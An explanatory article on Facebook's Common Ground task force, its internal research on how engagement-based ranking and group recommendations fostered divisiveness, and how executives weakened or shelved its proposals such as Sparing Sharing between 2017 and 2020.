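# Facebook's Common Ground project and its internal research on divisive ranking algorithms

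## How Facebook chose what people saw, and the warnings of 2016

Common Ground was a Facebook task force that spent much of 2017 and 2018 studying whether the company's products were setting users against one another, and what to change if they were. Facebook shelved the project in late summer 2018, as Seetharaman (2018) first disclosed in *Facebook’s lonely conservative takes on a power position*, published in The Wall Street Journal (the Journal). Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) gave a fuller account in the Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Senior executives had been warned in a 2018 slide that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", and they weakened or blocked many of the remedies their staff proposed.

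### Ranking by engagement

The News Feed, the stream of posts a user sees on opening Facebook, once ran in chronological order. By 2016, algorithms ranked the posts instead. They give each available post a value and sort the posts by it, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin explain in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Facebook told outsiders little more than that it was connecting them to "who and what matters most". Horwitz (2023), in *An excerpt from Jeff Horwitz’s Broken Code*, writes that Facebook was vague because detailed explanations of the News Feed had confused and unsettled users in focus groups. Much of what outsiders now know about how the ranking works comes from former employees, several of whom spoke to Hao (2021) for *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*.

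In Hao's account, the technique came from advertising. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who joined Facebook in 2012, led a team there that built models to predict which users would click on which ads. Engineers give an algorithm a large record of past behavior instead of writing the model's rules by hand. The algorithm finds correlations in that record, and the trained model uses them to score new cases. The News Feed team wanted models like these for posts.

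When a user opens Facebook, her friends, groups and pages have posted more than she will read. Models estimate how likely she is to like, comment on or share each post, based on what users have done before. The feed ranks the posts roughly in order of these estimates, highest first, so someone who responds to posts about dogs sees more of them from her friends. Engineers can then use her responses to train the models further.

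A second, slower loop determined which models Facebook used. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of its engineering team was using an in-house platform, FBLearner Flow, on which employees had already trained over a million models. Krishna Gade, engineering manager for the News Feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested each new model on a small subset of users and measured the change in likes, comments and shares. If a model lowered engagement too much, the team dropped it. Otherwise the model went live, and engineers kept monitoring engagement.

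Engagement here means almost any measured activity, even just looking at a post. One of Facebook's many measures of it, L6/7, was the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. (In January 2018 the company rebuilt the News Feed around a new engagement measure, "meaningful social interactions".) Two uses of engagement matter for the later dispute. Facebook's models predicted it, and new models had to pass a test based on it. The test applied even to models built for other purposes, such as catching posts that broke Facebook's rules, so a team could lose a model that did its job well because people clicked less.

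Employees had good reason to trust ranking. In an internal presentation in May 2018, one of them asked "Is Ranking Good?" and noted that even the question felt "slightly blasphemous". The employee wrote that the evidence for ranking was nearly universal, since usage fell immediately wherever Facebook switched it off. But the employee also warned that because ranking hides posts from friends users don't care about, users have little reason not to add such friends, and bad content can then travel farther through the larger network. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

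### Why divisive posts do well

Facebook's ranking system could favor divisive posts without anyone at the company intending it. For example, one post might patiently explain a town budget while another insults whoever voted for it. The insult would draw cheers from one side and furious replies from the other. A model trained to predict comments counts furious and friendly ones alike, so it learns that insulting posts get responses and scores the next one higher.

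Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly conceded the general tendency in a November 2018 note, which included a chart showing engagement rising as posts came closer to breaking the company's rules. Hao calls the chart simplified, and it is better read as an admission than as data. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg rejected the charge that algorithms feed people angry content because it is good for business. His denial was at least partly about motive, and the mechanism just described can operate without that motive.

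Horwitz told Hendrix (2023) that Facebook only introduced working hate-speech checks on its growth experiments in late 2019. These automated classifiers could flag changes that helped growth but also caused a spike in hate speech. If that date is right, a change tested in 2016 that raised both engagement and hostility would have looked like a success. This was partly a measurement problem. Horwitz told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that Facebook was driven by metrics but had no good metric for whether it was making the world worse.

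The company now describes broader goals. Meta (2023), Facebook's renamed parent company, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would not count a team as successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content. That statement describes the company's approach in 2023 and is not evidence of how teams worked in 2016.

### Group recommendations

Ranking mostly reorders posts from sources the user has already chosen. Facebook (2020) also told the Senate in written answers that most of what appears in a user's News Feed comes from friends, groups the user has joined and pages the user follows. Group recommendations influence which sources the user chooses. Features such as "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" show people groups they have not joined and may never have heard of. Accepting a single suggestion can affect a user's News Feed for years, because the group's posts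 become candidates for it every day until the user leaves the group.

It is much less clear how these tools chose groups in 2016 than how the News Feed chose posts. A witness before the January 6 Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, testified that Facebook's rules of thumb for judging the quality of groups were very similar to those for content, so groups with more engagement counted as better. The witness also gave a commercial reason: people who see only posts from friends and family have shorter sessions and see fewer ads. This testimony describes the platform several years after 2016, but if similar rules applied earlier, constant fighting among a group's members would have made Facebook more likely to recommend it.

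### Two things called polarization

Polarization can mean that people's opinions move apart, for instance on immigration or taxes. It can also mean that people come to dislike and distrust the other political side, which political scientists call affective polarization. The two don't always occur together. For example, two neighbors may want nearly the same tax rate and still despise each other's party.

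Facebook staff worked on both meanings of polarization. A former AI researcher who joined in 2018 told Hao that his team had tracked how strongly users agreed or disagreed on various issues and how their stances changed. "Study after study", he said, confirmed that models which maximize engagement increase polarization. This strong claim about opinions rests on one anonymous source. Hao describes no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how the team separated the effect of the models from changes in people who were already becoming more extreme. Common Ground worked on the other meaning. Its members wrote in 2018 that they would not build products to change anyone's beliefs, and they identified the vilification of opponents as the problem.

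### The 2016 presentation

The best-known finding in the affair predates Common Ground and concerns the growth of extremist groups, which is not strictly a measure of polarization in either sense. Horwitz and Seetharaman describe a 2016 internal presentation that lists Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, as its author. Lee had studied large German political groups and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. The material was racist, conspiracy-minded and pro-Russian. Most of the groups were private or secret, and a small number of hyperactive users had an outsized influence on them.

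The presentation included the widely quoted sentence "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of that activity, according to the presentation, came from "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Lee concluded, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem."

The 64% is a share of joins, and one person can join many groups. If nine people each joined one extremist group at a friend's invitation, and a tenth joined sixteen that Facebook suggested, recommendations would account for 16 of 25 joins, or 64%, but for only one person in ten. A share of members would be different again, because it would include people who had joined years before and exclude those who had quit.

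This distinction is missing from almost every retelling. Frank Pallone, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Zuckerberg at the 2021 hearing about research showing that 64% "of the members" had joined because of Facebook's recommendations. The host of Community Signal spoke of 64% of new people joining, and the witness before the January 6 Committee remembered the figure as 65% of the people who joined neo-Nazi groups in Germany. The share of people could be higher or lower than 64%, and nobody outside the company can work it out from what the Journal printed.

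The public also does not know how Lee defined "extremist", how many groups she counted, how large a "large" group was, or over what period she counted joins. The quoted sentence does not make clear whether "all" covered only Germany or other countries too. "Due to" probably refers to users who joined by clicking on a suggestion, and some of them would have found the group anyway.

The most serious omission is a comparison with other kinds of groups. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools were promoting extremist groups no more than others, and Facebook had only failed to exclude them. If the figure for gardening groups was 30%, the tools were favoring extremist groups. Lee's conclusion holds either way, because Facebook was still steering people into extremist groups, but the remedy would differ. Removing extremist groups from the suggestions might be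 enough if the tools treated all groups alike, but if they favored extremist groups, the way they scored groups would need repair.

Facebook has not disputed the number in any of its reported replies. It declined to tell the Journal what it had done about the problem, and Lee did not respond to the reporters. Other employees told them that the problem was not limited to Germany or to groups. Zuckerberg came closest to an official confirmation when he told Pallone, under questioning, "I have seen the study." He connected it with the run-up to a German election before Pallone moved on.

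### After the election

The Journal gives only the year of Lee's presentation, so it may have come before or after the US presidential election of November 2016. The election changed the mood at Facebook, where staff had largely taken for granted that connecting people improved them. Horwitz told Hendrix that many employees could hardly believe their platform was compatible with Donald Trump's victory, and that a lot of them, and some executives, wondered for the first time whether they had overstated the good it did. By his account, they were doubting the product rather than wishing they had tilted it against Trump.

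Eli Pariser, who co-directed a project on healthier digital spaces and had talked with Facebook officials about polarization, recalled a period of sincere soul-searching, which he summed up as "what if we really did mess up the world?" Zuckerberg voiced concern in public and in private about sensationalism and polarization. The company was also alarmed for business reasons, because news of Russian interference in the election, and later the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data, hurt a metric it called "Cares About You". Horwitz thinks this drove much of the hiring of staff to work on such problems, and he calls that hiring partly forced and "panic-driven". The 2017 research began while conscience and panic were both pushing the company to act.

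### What the public record consists of

All of this is known from only a few sources. The Journal's report of December 2018 was mainly about Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and covered Common Ground briefly, citing people familiar with the decision. The report of May 2020 added internal documents and many more details. For his 2023 book, *Broken Code*, Horwitz had more than 20,000 pages of unredacted company documents and could contact the people who had done the work. The three accounts are not independent, because Seetharaman wrote or co-wrote both newspaper reports and Horwitz co-wrote the second. Hao and members of Congress also rely on the Journal when they cite the 64% figure.

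The remaining source is the Facebook Papers, a collection of more than 1,300 documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to Congress and that journalists obtained in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo had published by June 2023, including a batch on polarization. No title on the list matches Lee's 2016 presentation or the 2018 presentation about the brain's attraction to divisiveness.

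In February 2021, four congressional committee leaders wrote to Zuckerberg requesting copies of both presentations, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Leaders Demand Answers from Facebook for Knowingly Permitting Extremism & Disinformation* (2021). If Facebook handed them over, the committee does not seem to have released them, and no full copy of either appears to be public. Outsiders have the 64% figure only in one quoted sentence, without the surrounding slides.

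## What Common Ground studied and proposed, 2017 to 2018

Facebook had started Common Ground by the summer of 2017. Seetharaman wrote in her first report that the company spent more than a year on research and discussion before it shelved the project in late summer 2018. The aim was to get users with different political beliefs to deal with each other in "less-hostile ways". Engineers and researchers from several parts of the company worked on it.

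### Cox's backing and the two kinds of team

Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer and one of Zuckerberg's top deputies, championed Common Ground. Horwitz told Community Signal that Cox was its "chief patron" and that it existed because Cox wanted it to work, though he did not run it. According to Facebook's *Chris Cox Dives Deep with “Wired”* (2018), Cox had just become head of product for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp as well as Facebook itself.

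Some of the task force's ideas resembled ones Zuckerberg had already published. In a February 2017 open letter, reproduced in *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto* (Ingram, 2017), he wrote that he was even more focused on sensationalism and polarization than on fake news. He thought that showing people an article from the opposite side could backfire by making that side look foreign. He suggested that people who first connected over a sports team or a TV show would find it easier to talk about their disagreements. He also planned tools for dividing large groups into smaller communities. Horwitz and Seetharaman don't claim that the letter led to Common Ground, but the task force's members had some reason to think they were working on something the chief executive wanted.

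Common Ground worked on polarization directly. The Integrity Teams, which Facebook created in the same period and spread around the company, came to the problem through their work on reducing fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts. They found that a small pool of hyperpartisan users accounted for a disproportionate share of the bad behavior, which led to the proposal known as Sparing Sharing. Horwitz describes Common Ground's approach as more academic. Its results were also harder to check, because it aimed to change how people treated each other, whereas an Integrity engineer could count fake accounts before and after a change.

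### The slide about the human brain

A Facebook team wrote in 2018 that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." The team warned senior executives that, if left unchecked, Facebook would feed users "more and more divisive content" to win their attention and keep them on the platform longer.

Horwitz and Seetharaman credit the slide only to "a Facebook Inc. team", which may or may not have been Common Ground. Other staff were working on related problems. For example, Nguyen, Franco and Chakrabarti (2018) presented the Civic Engagement Team's work in *Improving Civic Discourse on Facebook* at a conference in Lisbon that April. The Journal's reporters also don't describe the study behind the slide, so readers have to judge the slide on its wording, which combines a claim about people, a claim about software and a forecast.

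Facebook's engagement data could show that people responded to divisive posts, but not that they were attracted to them, plausible as that is. Someone who writes a furious reply may wish she had never seen the post. The data may also reflect the habits of a minority of users more than a trait of the human brain. Facebook recommended content partly based on total engagement, and its heaviest users liked, commented and reshared far more than anyone else. Horwitz compares this in *Broken Code* to a democracy in which everyone "could vote whenever they liked and as frequently as they wished". An internal analysis found that these users tended to favor edgier content and were more prone to extreme partisanship. If they supplied most of the responses to divisive posts, the average user may have had little taste for such posts, and reducing heavy users' influence might have made recommendations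 much less divisive.

The claim about the algorithms has better support, because ranking posts by predicted responses favors whatever gets responses. But "exploit" makes this sound deliberate. Horwitz is more careful in his book, writing that by 2020 Facebook could accurately deny that the News Feed promoted hate and lies in order to grow, but not that promoting growth boosted them as a side effect.

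The forecast is the hardest part to support. Suppose one in ten of the posts available to a user is divisive, and ranking by engagement raises this to one in five of the posts she sees. The share then stays at one in five unless some kind of feedback raises it further. Her friends and the pages she follows might notice that divisive posts spread widely and post more of them, she might develop a taste for them, or engineers might keep choosing new models that are better at finding them. The published quotations don't show which of these processes the team had in mind or whether it had measured any of them.

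The slide's forecast is also about what people see, which is different from how they feel about each other. Newton, in *How to think about polarization on Facebook*, reports that the company's executives closely read a working paper by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that affective polarization was falling in several large, modern countries with high internet use. That is good evidence against the idea that social media makes people everywhere hate their opponents. But the forecast could still be right about the News Feed in those countries, since people can see more insults without coming to hate anyone. Horwitz and Seetharaman summarize the internal research more modestly than the slide does, reporting that Facebook found its platform aggravated polarization "in some cases".

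### Hobby groups and hostile groups

Common Ground's best-documented finding is that some interest groups, often hobby groups with no explicit ideology, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. Its data scientists also found that other groups seemed to encourage people to fight, spread falsehoods or demonize outsiders.

Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that more than a billion people were active members of groups, and that most joined because a friend invited them or Facebook suggested it, rather than looking for groups on their own. If some kinds of group made people more tolerant and others made them more hostile, the company could do good just by changing which groups it suggested.

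The finding doesn't establish that hobby groups teach Democrats and Republicans to get along, though. A quilting group may instead attract people who never much minded each other's politics. Facebook could have tested this by suggesting hobby groups to a random half of a set of users and later comparing how the two halves treated their political opponents. Horwitz and Seetharaman mention no such experiment, and they don't report how many groups of each kind the data scientists found or how the data scientists decided that a group was constructive.

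### What the team ruled out

The staff working on these problems promised not to try to change anyone's beliefs, and decided that Facebook should not police opinions, stop conflict on the platform or prevent people from forming communities. To counter vilification, they planned to build products "that increase empathy, understanding, and humanization of the 'other side'". Horwitz gives the example of parents with different views about vaccination schedules, who could go on disagreeing as long as nobody thought the other parents should be jailed for child abuse. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* similarly distinguishes destructive conflict, in which people demonize each other, from constructive conflict.

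The limits had a practical advantage, since a company that took no position on vaccines or taxes could hope to avoid being accused of favoring one side. But they are harder to keep than they sound. "Those people are evil" is a belief, and a product that makes users see the other side as human works by weakening that belief. Some groups also deserve harsh words. Even if the rule is worded neutrally, someone has to use political judgment to decide whether an angry post about a militia is vilification or a fair warning.

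### The proposals

Horwitz said Facebook talked in public as if it could only take a post down or leave it up, and he was surprised by how many other options it had. Common Ground's known proposals were among those other options.

One proposal would have helped moderators when a heated topic took over a group. If two members of a parenting group started fighting about vaccinations, the moderators could limit how often people posted on the subject or open a temporary subgroup where the argument could continue while everyone else returned to other topics.

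This proposal fits the team's limits because nobody has to stop arguing and someone who knows the group makes the decision. But it depends on moderators who want peace, and in a group that exists to demonize outsiders, the moderators may be the worst offenders. A subgroup could also make the quarrel nastier, since it would contain only the people who cared most.

Another idea was for the recommendation tools to suggest a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. Horwitz and Seetharaman don't explain how this would have worked. The simplest way would be to reserve a few places in each list of suggestions for groups that the model scores lower. Someone whose groups are all political might then see a fishing club and a local choir. He would probably join fewer of the suggested groups, at least at first, because the model gives low scores to groups it predicts he will ignore.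 A wider range of suggestions could also show a choir singer a conspiracy group, unless Facebook could tell welcoming groups from hostile ones.

Two more proposals dealt with ranking. Engadget's *Facebook axed political discussion feature over fear of bias allegations*, which summarizes the Journal's 2018 report, describes a News Feed change that would have boosted posts that people of different political ideologies liked, shared or commented on. Suppose two posts get 100 likes each, one with 95 from liberals and 5 from conservatives, and the other with 50 from each. A ranking based only on the number of likes would treat them as equal, but the new ranking would put the second higher. Facebook would have needed at least a rough estimate of each user's politics. The change avoids the danger Zuckerberg had described in his letter, because it promotes posts that already appeal to both sides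 instead of showing people articles from the other side.

Comments make this harder. A post that insults conservatives might get 50 approving comments from liberals and 50 angry ones from conservatives. A formula that counts only who responded would score it as a post that brings the two sides together. Facebook could have ignored comments or tried to judge their tone, but the published summaries don't show what the team planned. Researchers have since tested similar ranking methods.

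The other ranking proposal was to make some comments less prominent, but accounts differ on which ones. According to Engadget, Facebook would have played down comments that led to vitriolic discussions, while The Verge (2018), summarizing the same Journal report, refers to "hateful" comments. The difference matters because a mild question about abortion can start a vicious fight, and a hateful remark may get no reply. A model can search for hateful comments by their wording, but to find comments that start fights, it has to predict how other people will respond. It would end up demoting comments from some users who had done nothing wrong.

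The Verge also describes Common Ground as bringing together several projects, so some of these ideas may have started elsewhere in the company. It is also unclear what became of them. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied that the Journal had relied on "a couple of isolated initiatives" and that the research had informed dozens of other changes and new products. He listed better ranking of comments among the company's improvements but did not connect it to Common Ground, so the proposal may have survived in some form or the company may have arrived at the change separately.

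### What the proposals would cost

In a mid-2018 document, Common Ground warned that its work might lower engagement and called some of its own proposals "antigrowth". A timeout cuts short a busy argument, and comments that start fights get replies. The team was in effect asking for an exception to Facebook's usual engagement test. Horwitz and Seetharaman report no estimate of the lost engagement, so the size of that exception is unclear. Some of the loss might have been temporary if people who had left because of the fighting came back.

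The team also wrote that its proposals would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". This was compatible with the team's promise not to change people's beliefs, because Facebook could set rules for how people argued without favoring either side. It would still have had to defend those rules to users who felt that their opponents deserved harsh treatment.

According to the same document, Facebook would have to partner with academics and nonprofits to give credibility to changes that affected public conversation. "People don't trust us," Facebook staff wrote in a presentation that summer. Horwitz thinks the team had a point, since people would have been suspicious even of a change that worked. But this distrust also made partners harder to find. The Cambridge Analytica scandal was in the news, and it was an awkward time to admit that the platform had problems.

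### No measure of success

Horwitz believes Facebook's lack of a good metric for its effect on the world "really hamstrung this effort internally". Executives could see how much a proposal reduced engagement, but they had no accepted measure of its benefit. He said people could reason that if they couldn't quantify a problem, they would never know whether they had solved it, so perhaps they should move on.

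Facebook had a usable signal for sensational headlines. As Zuckerberg explained in the 2017 letter that Ingram reproduced, a headline is probably sensational if people become less likely to share the story after reading it. Contempt is harder to detect from behavior. A count of hostile comments would fall by the same amount whether two people had learned some respect for each other or one had blocked the other. Tracking people's opinions on issues, as one Facebook team reportedly did, would not have helped, because Common Ground was not meant to change those opinions.

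Surveys could have come closer to measuring polarization. One common measure of affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people view the party they favor and the party they oppose. Someone who rates her own party at 80 out of 100 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. Facebook could have surveyed users with and without a new feature and compared their gaps. But a single feature would probably change the gap only slightly, and questions about parties would not measure how much parents despise each other over vaccines.

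Newton likewise wrote in 2020 that even a chief executive who regarded polarization as an enemy would have no obvious metric to rally the company around. Outsiders are still trying to develop one. *Polarization Footprint Method* (Puig Larrauri, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure affective polarization on social media platforms, covering both people's attitudes and their norms.

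## How the proposals were weakened and shelved, 2017 to 2020

Facebook had no accepted measure of the proposals' potential benefits, so executives judged them largely by what might go wrong. Joel Kaplan was the executive best known for raising the political risks.

### Kaplan and the accusation of bias

Kaplan, Facebook's global policy chief, had been a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. Engineers and product teams had long made the decisions about the News Feed. Horwitz and Seetharaman date Kaplan's greater involvement in ranking from a controversy that began in the spring of 2016, when Gizmodo published a former Facebook curator's allegation that the company's news curators suppressed stories from right-leaning outlets. Facebook responded by dropping its human editors, according to Newsweek's *Is Silicon Valley Silencing Conservatives on Social Media?* Colin Stretch, then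 Facebook's general counsel, told Congress that an internal review hadn't substantiated the claims, but the company's reputation among conservatives had already suffered.

Kaplan had raised concerns about uneven effects before Common Ground existed. In the weeks after the 2016 election, Facebook's Project P (for propaganda) found dozens of pages that had spread false news. Nearly all were based overseas and had financial motives, and they clearly leaned right. *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020) reports that Kaplan objected in a December videoconference, "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives." Because the pages were mostly foreign businesses, he was presumably worried about their American readers or about how the removals would look.

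By 2018, Kaplan often decided politically sensitive questions and used that power to postpone or kill projects that might upset conservatives, according to the Journal's first report, as republished by Fox News. Zuckerberg backed him, and in April 2018 told lawmakers that concerns about liberal bias were fair because Silicon Valley "is an extremely left-leaning place". That summer Kaplan pushed for a partnership with the fact-checking arm of The Daily Caller, a right-wing news site, although other executives argued that the site published misinformation. Zuckerberg appeared to side with Kaplan, but the debate ended in November when the fact-checking operation lost its accreditation.

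### Eat Your Veggies

Facebook staff nicknamed the review of integrity changes to ranking "Eat Your Veggies". Engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments had to approve every significant change. Engineers also had to list ways their proposal could go badly for the company, Horwitz told Community Signal. He thought the process favored the status quo, and that engineers had nothing to gain and a lot to lose.

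Disapproval from Kaplan's team or the communications department could end a project. Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review process, told the Journal that when reviewers couldn't agree, staff wrote up the competing views and took them to Zuckerberg. She thought the process addressed a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Engineers used to autonomy had "over-rotated a bit" after the election, she said, and the meetings kept this in check.

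Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, gave a different reason in 2020. He wrote that Facebook had created the process to vet new products before launch, because critics had rightly complained that technology companies didn't anticipate unintended uses of their products. Both reasons may have played a part, but Rosen's would apply at least as strongly to changes meant to increase growth. If Horwitz's date is right, Facebook had no working hate-speech checks on those changes until late 2019. Horwitz told Hendrix that when the checks arrived, staff realized six months of growth work had been undoing their integrity work on ranking. So Facebook was checking its harm-reduction changes for political side effects while it couldn't reliably tell whether its growth changes were spreading hate speech.

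Horwitz also acknowledged that this was probably how the process should have worked from the company's point of view. Facebook had more than 45,000 employees by 2020, and a ranking change could create legal and political problems that its engineers would not have to handle.

### Neutral rules and uneven effects

Integrity staff found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, and outside observers were documenting the same gap. As a result, even a rule that ignored politics could affect conservatives more. For example, if 300 right-wing and 100 left-wing publishers of equal size all used clickbait headlines, and Facebook cut the reach of each by 10%, the right would lose three times as much reach in total. Facebook's actual attempts to reduce clickbait also affected conservative content more in aggregate.

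Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the integrity team for the News Feed, told the Journal that proposals like his affected conservatives more in the United States, but that the opposite was true in other countries. This is some evidence that the imbalance came from who was misusing the platform in each country rather than from a bias in the rules. He complained that executives focused narrowly on American politics, though Facebook's ranking served users worldwide.

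Kaplan's side still had a point, because a rule that is neutral on its face can reflect the politics of the people who decided which behavior was a problem. Facebook could have checked for this by comparing publishers on the left and right that behaved in the same way. Research on Twitter by MIT and Yale researchers shows why the comparison matters. They found that Republicans were much more likely to be suspended there, but had also posted substantially more misinformation, so a nonpartisan policy could explain the gap. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe that work in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*. None of the published accounts of Eat Your Veggies mentions a similar check at Facebook.

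### Sparing Sharing

The dispute over the Sparing Sharing proposal is the best-documented case. Gomez Uribe had run Netflix's recommendation system before Cox persuaded him to join Facebook in January 2017. Within a few months he was pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Facebook's engagement measures gave someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts more influence than someone who responded to 15. Hyperactive accounts tended to be partisan, and some were on the platform up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts.

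Facebook publicly accepted a narrow version of the argument in June 2017. Adam Mosseri, then vice president for the News Feed, wrote that a "tiny group" of people routinely shared vast numbers of public posts, effectively spamming everyone else. Fortune (2017) reported that the company gave lower priority to links from these people, but not to their photos or other posts.

Sparing Sharing would have gone further by reducing the spread of anything that hyperactive users disproportionately favored, no matter who had posted it. Horwitz gave the example of Occupy Democrats, a left-wing page. If a small core of fans each posted its links hundreds of times, those links would count for less than an article that many people had shared once or twice.

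Gomez Uribe called the proposal "the happy face", after a chart of its effects. Users on the far right and far left would lose influence, and users in the middle would gain it. The curve would look like a smile if the chart showed how much influence each group lost. Facebook's data scientists thought the change could also protect the platform from spam and coordinated manipulation of the kind Russia had attempted in 2016. Barrett (2024) writes in *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*, a review of Horwitz's book, that the change improved almost all integrity measures, since hyperactive users were more inclined to share misinformation, hate speech and clickbait.

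Kaplan and other senior executives objected that the change might harm a hypothetical Girl Scout troop. If the girls became super-sharers to promote their cookies, Kaplan said, Facebook would be unfairly holding them back for their dedication. He later told the Journal that he didn't remember using this example, but that he had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. According to Barrett's account of Horwitz's book, Kaplan also argued that the change would disproportionately affect conservative publishers and activists, because hyperactive conservatives were far more common on Facebook than hyperactive liberals.

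The Girl Scout objection has merit. A small charity may depend on three dedicated volunteers, and a count of shares doesn't show whether someone is dedicated or manipulative. But Sparing Sharing would have given their extra activity less weight without banning it, and the troop could have made up for the loss by getting more neighbors to share the cookie post once. Horwitz said that many recommendation systems limit the weight of their heaviest users. The objection about conservatives is also compatible with the symmetrical chart, because if every hyperactive account lost the same fraction of its influence, the side with more such accounts would lose more overall.

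The dispute reached Zuckerberg in late 2017, and he listened for about ten minutes. According to the book, he said, "Do it, but cut the weighting by 80 percent," and told the team not to bring him something like this again. The Journal's sources were people briefed on the meeting, so the wording may be secondhand.

The real formula is not public, but an invented example shows what such a cut could mean. Suppose ten accounts each share publisher A's articles 150 times, and 1,000 accounts each share publisher B's articles once. A simple count puts A ahead by 1,500 to 1,000. Now suppose Facebook takes the square root of each account's shares before adding them up. Each of A's ten accounts then counts for about 12.2 instead of 150, so A's total falls to about 122. B's total stays at 1,000, because the square root of one is one. The correction removes about 1,378 points from A. At one-fifth strength,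 it removes only about 276, which leaves A still ahead with about 1,224.

Facebook could have cut the weighting by 80% in a different way that preserved more of the rule's effect. Taking a square root means raising a number to the power 0.5, and a plain count uses the power 1. If Facebook had moved the power a fifth of the way from 1 to 0.5, to 0.9, A would have scored about 909 and B would still have won.

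Horwitz concludes in his book that the reduced version would not meaningfully change the platform, although he told Community Signal that some people at the company had seen the decision as a victory for the idea. Gomez Uribe left Facebook and the technology industry within the year. He confirmed to the Journal that he had advocated Sparing Sharing, and said he had left because he was frustrated with the executives.

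Horwitz told Hendrix in 2023 that, apart from a few small changes in recent years, a user who wrote 100 comments still had 100 times the influence of someone who wrote one. If that is roughly right, the weakened rule either had little lasting effect or applied to only some kinds of activity. Horwitz also described a Facebook data scientist's finding that people who sent more than 100 friend requests a day accounted for half of all friending activity. Colleagues asked for proof that this was a problem. According to WNYC's *Facebook's 'Superusers'*, outside researchers later found that a very small and often abusive minority was largely responsible for much of what rose to the top of everyone's News Feed.

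Senator Chris Coons asked the company directly about Sparing Sharing after a 2021 hearing. Meta answered in February 2023 without mentioning the proposal, but it endorsed the underlying principle, writing that content in the feed should be "representative of the whole community" and not only of people who share excessively. Meta also said that it limited how many group invitations a person could send in a day.

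### Other proposals

Negative reviews from the policy team ended work on a classification system for hyperpolarized content. The system would have helped engineers demote this content and estimate how much of it users saw, so Facebook may also have lost a way to measure the problem. The Eat Your Veggies review separately stopped an attempt to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. The reviewers had a stronger case here, because the rule singled out political content. Its supporters could have replied that misleading headlines about elections do more damage than those about subjects such as diets.

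Facebook adopted other changes in weaker form. It promoted news stories that engaged a broad range of users rather than mostly partisans, which resembles Common Ground's proposal to boost posts with cross-party appeal. It also penalized publishers that repeatedly shared false news or sent users to pages full of ads. Horwitz and Seetharaman call these partial victories but don't report how much reviewers weakened each one, so the size of the reduction is publicly known only for Sparing Sharing.

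### The end of Common Ground

Pariser, the outside researcher, thought the company's self-critical mood after 2016 began to change in March 2018 with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. People inside Facebook concluded that the press would hate them whatever they did. In September 2018 the company reorganized its News Feed team, and managers told employees that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see or post hostile material about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress it unless it broke a specific rule. This removed most of the justification for Common Ground, which dealt with hostility that the rules allowed.

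Cox left in March 2019 after disagreements over the company's move toward private, encrypted messaging. People involved said he had lost most of his fights over integrity ranking and Common Ground. His departure left the staff still working on such projects without a senior advocate. The Common Ground team disbanded. The Integrity Teams continued, but many of their senior members left the company or moved to Instagram.

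The Journal's two reports seem to date the project's end differently. Seetharaman wrote in December 2018 that Facebook had shelved it late that summer. The 2020 article mentions the team's disbanding only after Cox's departure and gives no date for it. Both can be right if executives stopped the main proposals in late summer, the September reorganization turned that decision into general policy, and a smaller group carried on for some months. The Journal's reporters don't describe this sequence, but it fits their mention of "remaining staffers" when Cox left.

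The two reports also differ on the reasons. The 2018 report emphasized Kaplan's objections and the fear that conservatives would accuse Facebook of bias. A summary on Citi Newsroom adds that other executives shared his worry about the effect on conservative users. The 2020 report also cited Kaplan's argument that efforts to make conversations more civil were "paternalistic", Zuckerberg's fading interest and the pressure of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Kaplan is central to both accounts, but Zuckerberg personally settled the one dispute known in detail, and the later report makes it harder to treat Common Ground's end as Kaplan's decision alone.

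Zuckerberg's public position had also moved. In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, he said, "You can't impose tolerance top-down." In January 2020 he promised to stand up against people who said new online communities were dividing society. Cox returned as chief product officer that June, two weeks after the Journal's second report. Horwitz told Community Signal that some supporters of the polarization work were pleased, and that others recalled Cox had left because the company was going to do what Zuckerberg wanted.

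### The company's defense

Kaplan told the Journal that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion. Where he had blocked proposals, he said he wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the way Facebook made such changes. This is a serious defense, because little evidence has emerged that Common Ground's ideas would have worked, and a careful reviewer could reasonably have asked for a successful experiment first. It is a weaker defense of the Sparing Sharing decision. Zuckerberg told the team not to return with similar proposals, and nobody has described any evidence that one-fifth was the right strength for the rule, though launching at that strength can be a sensible trial.

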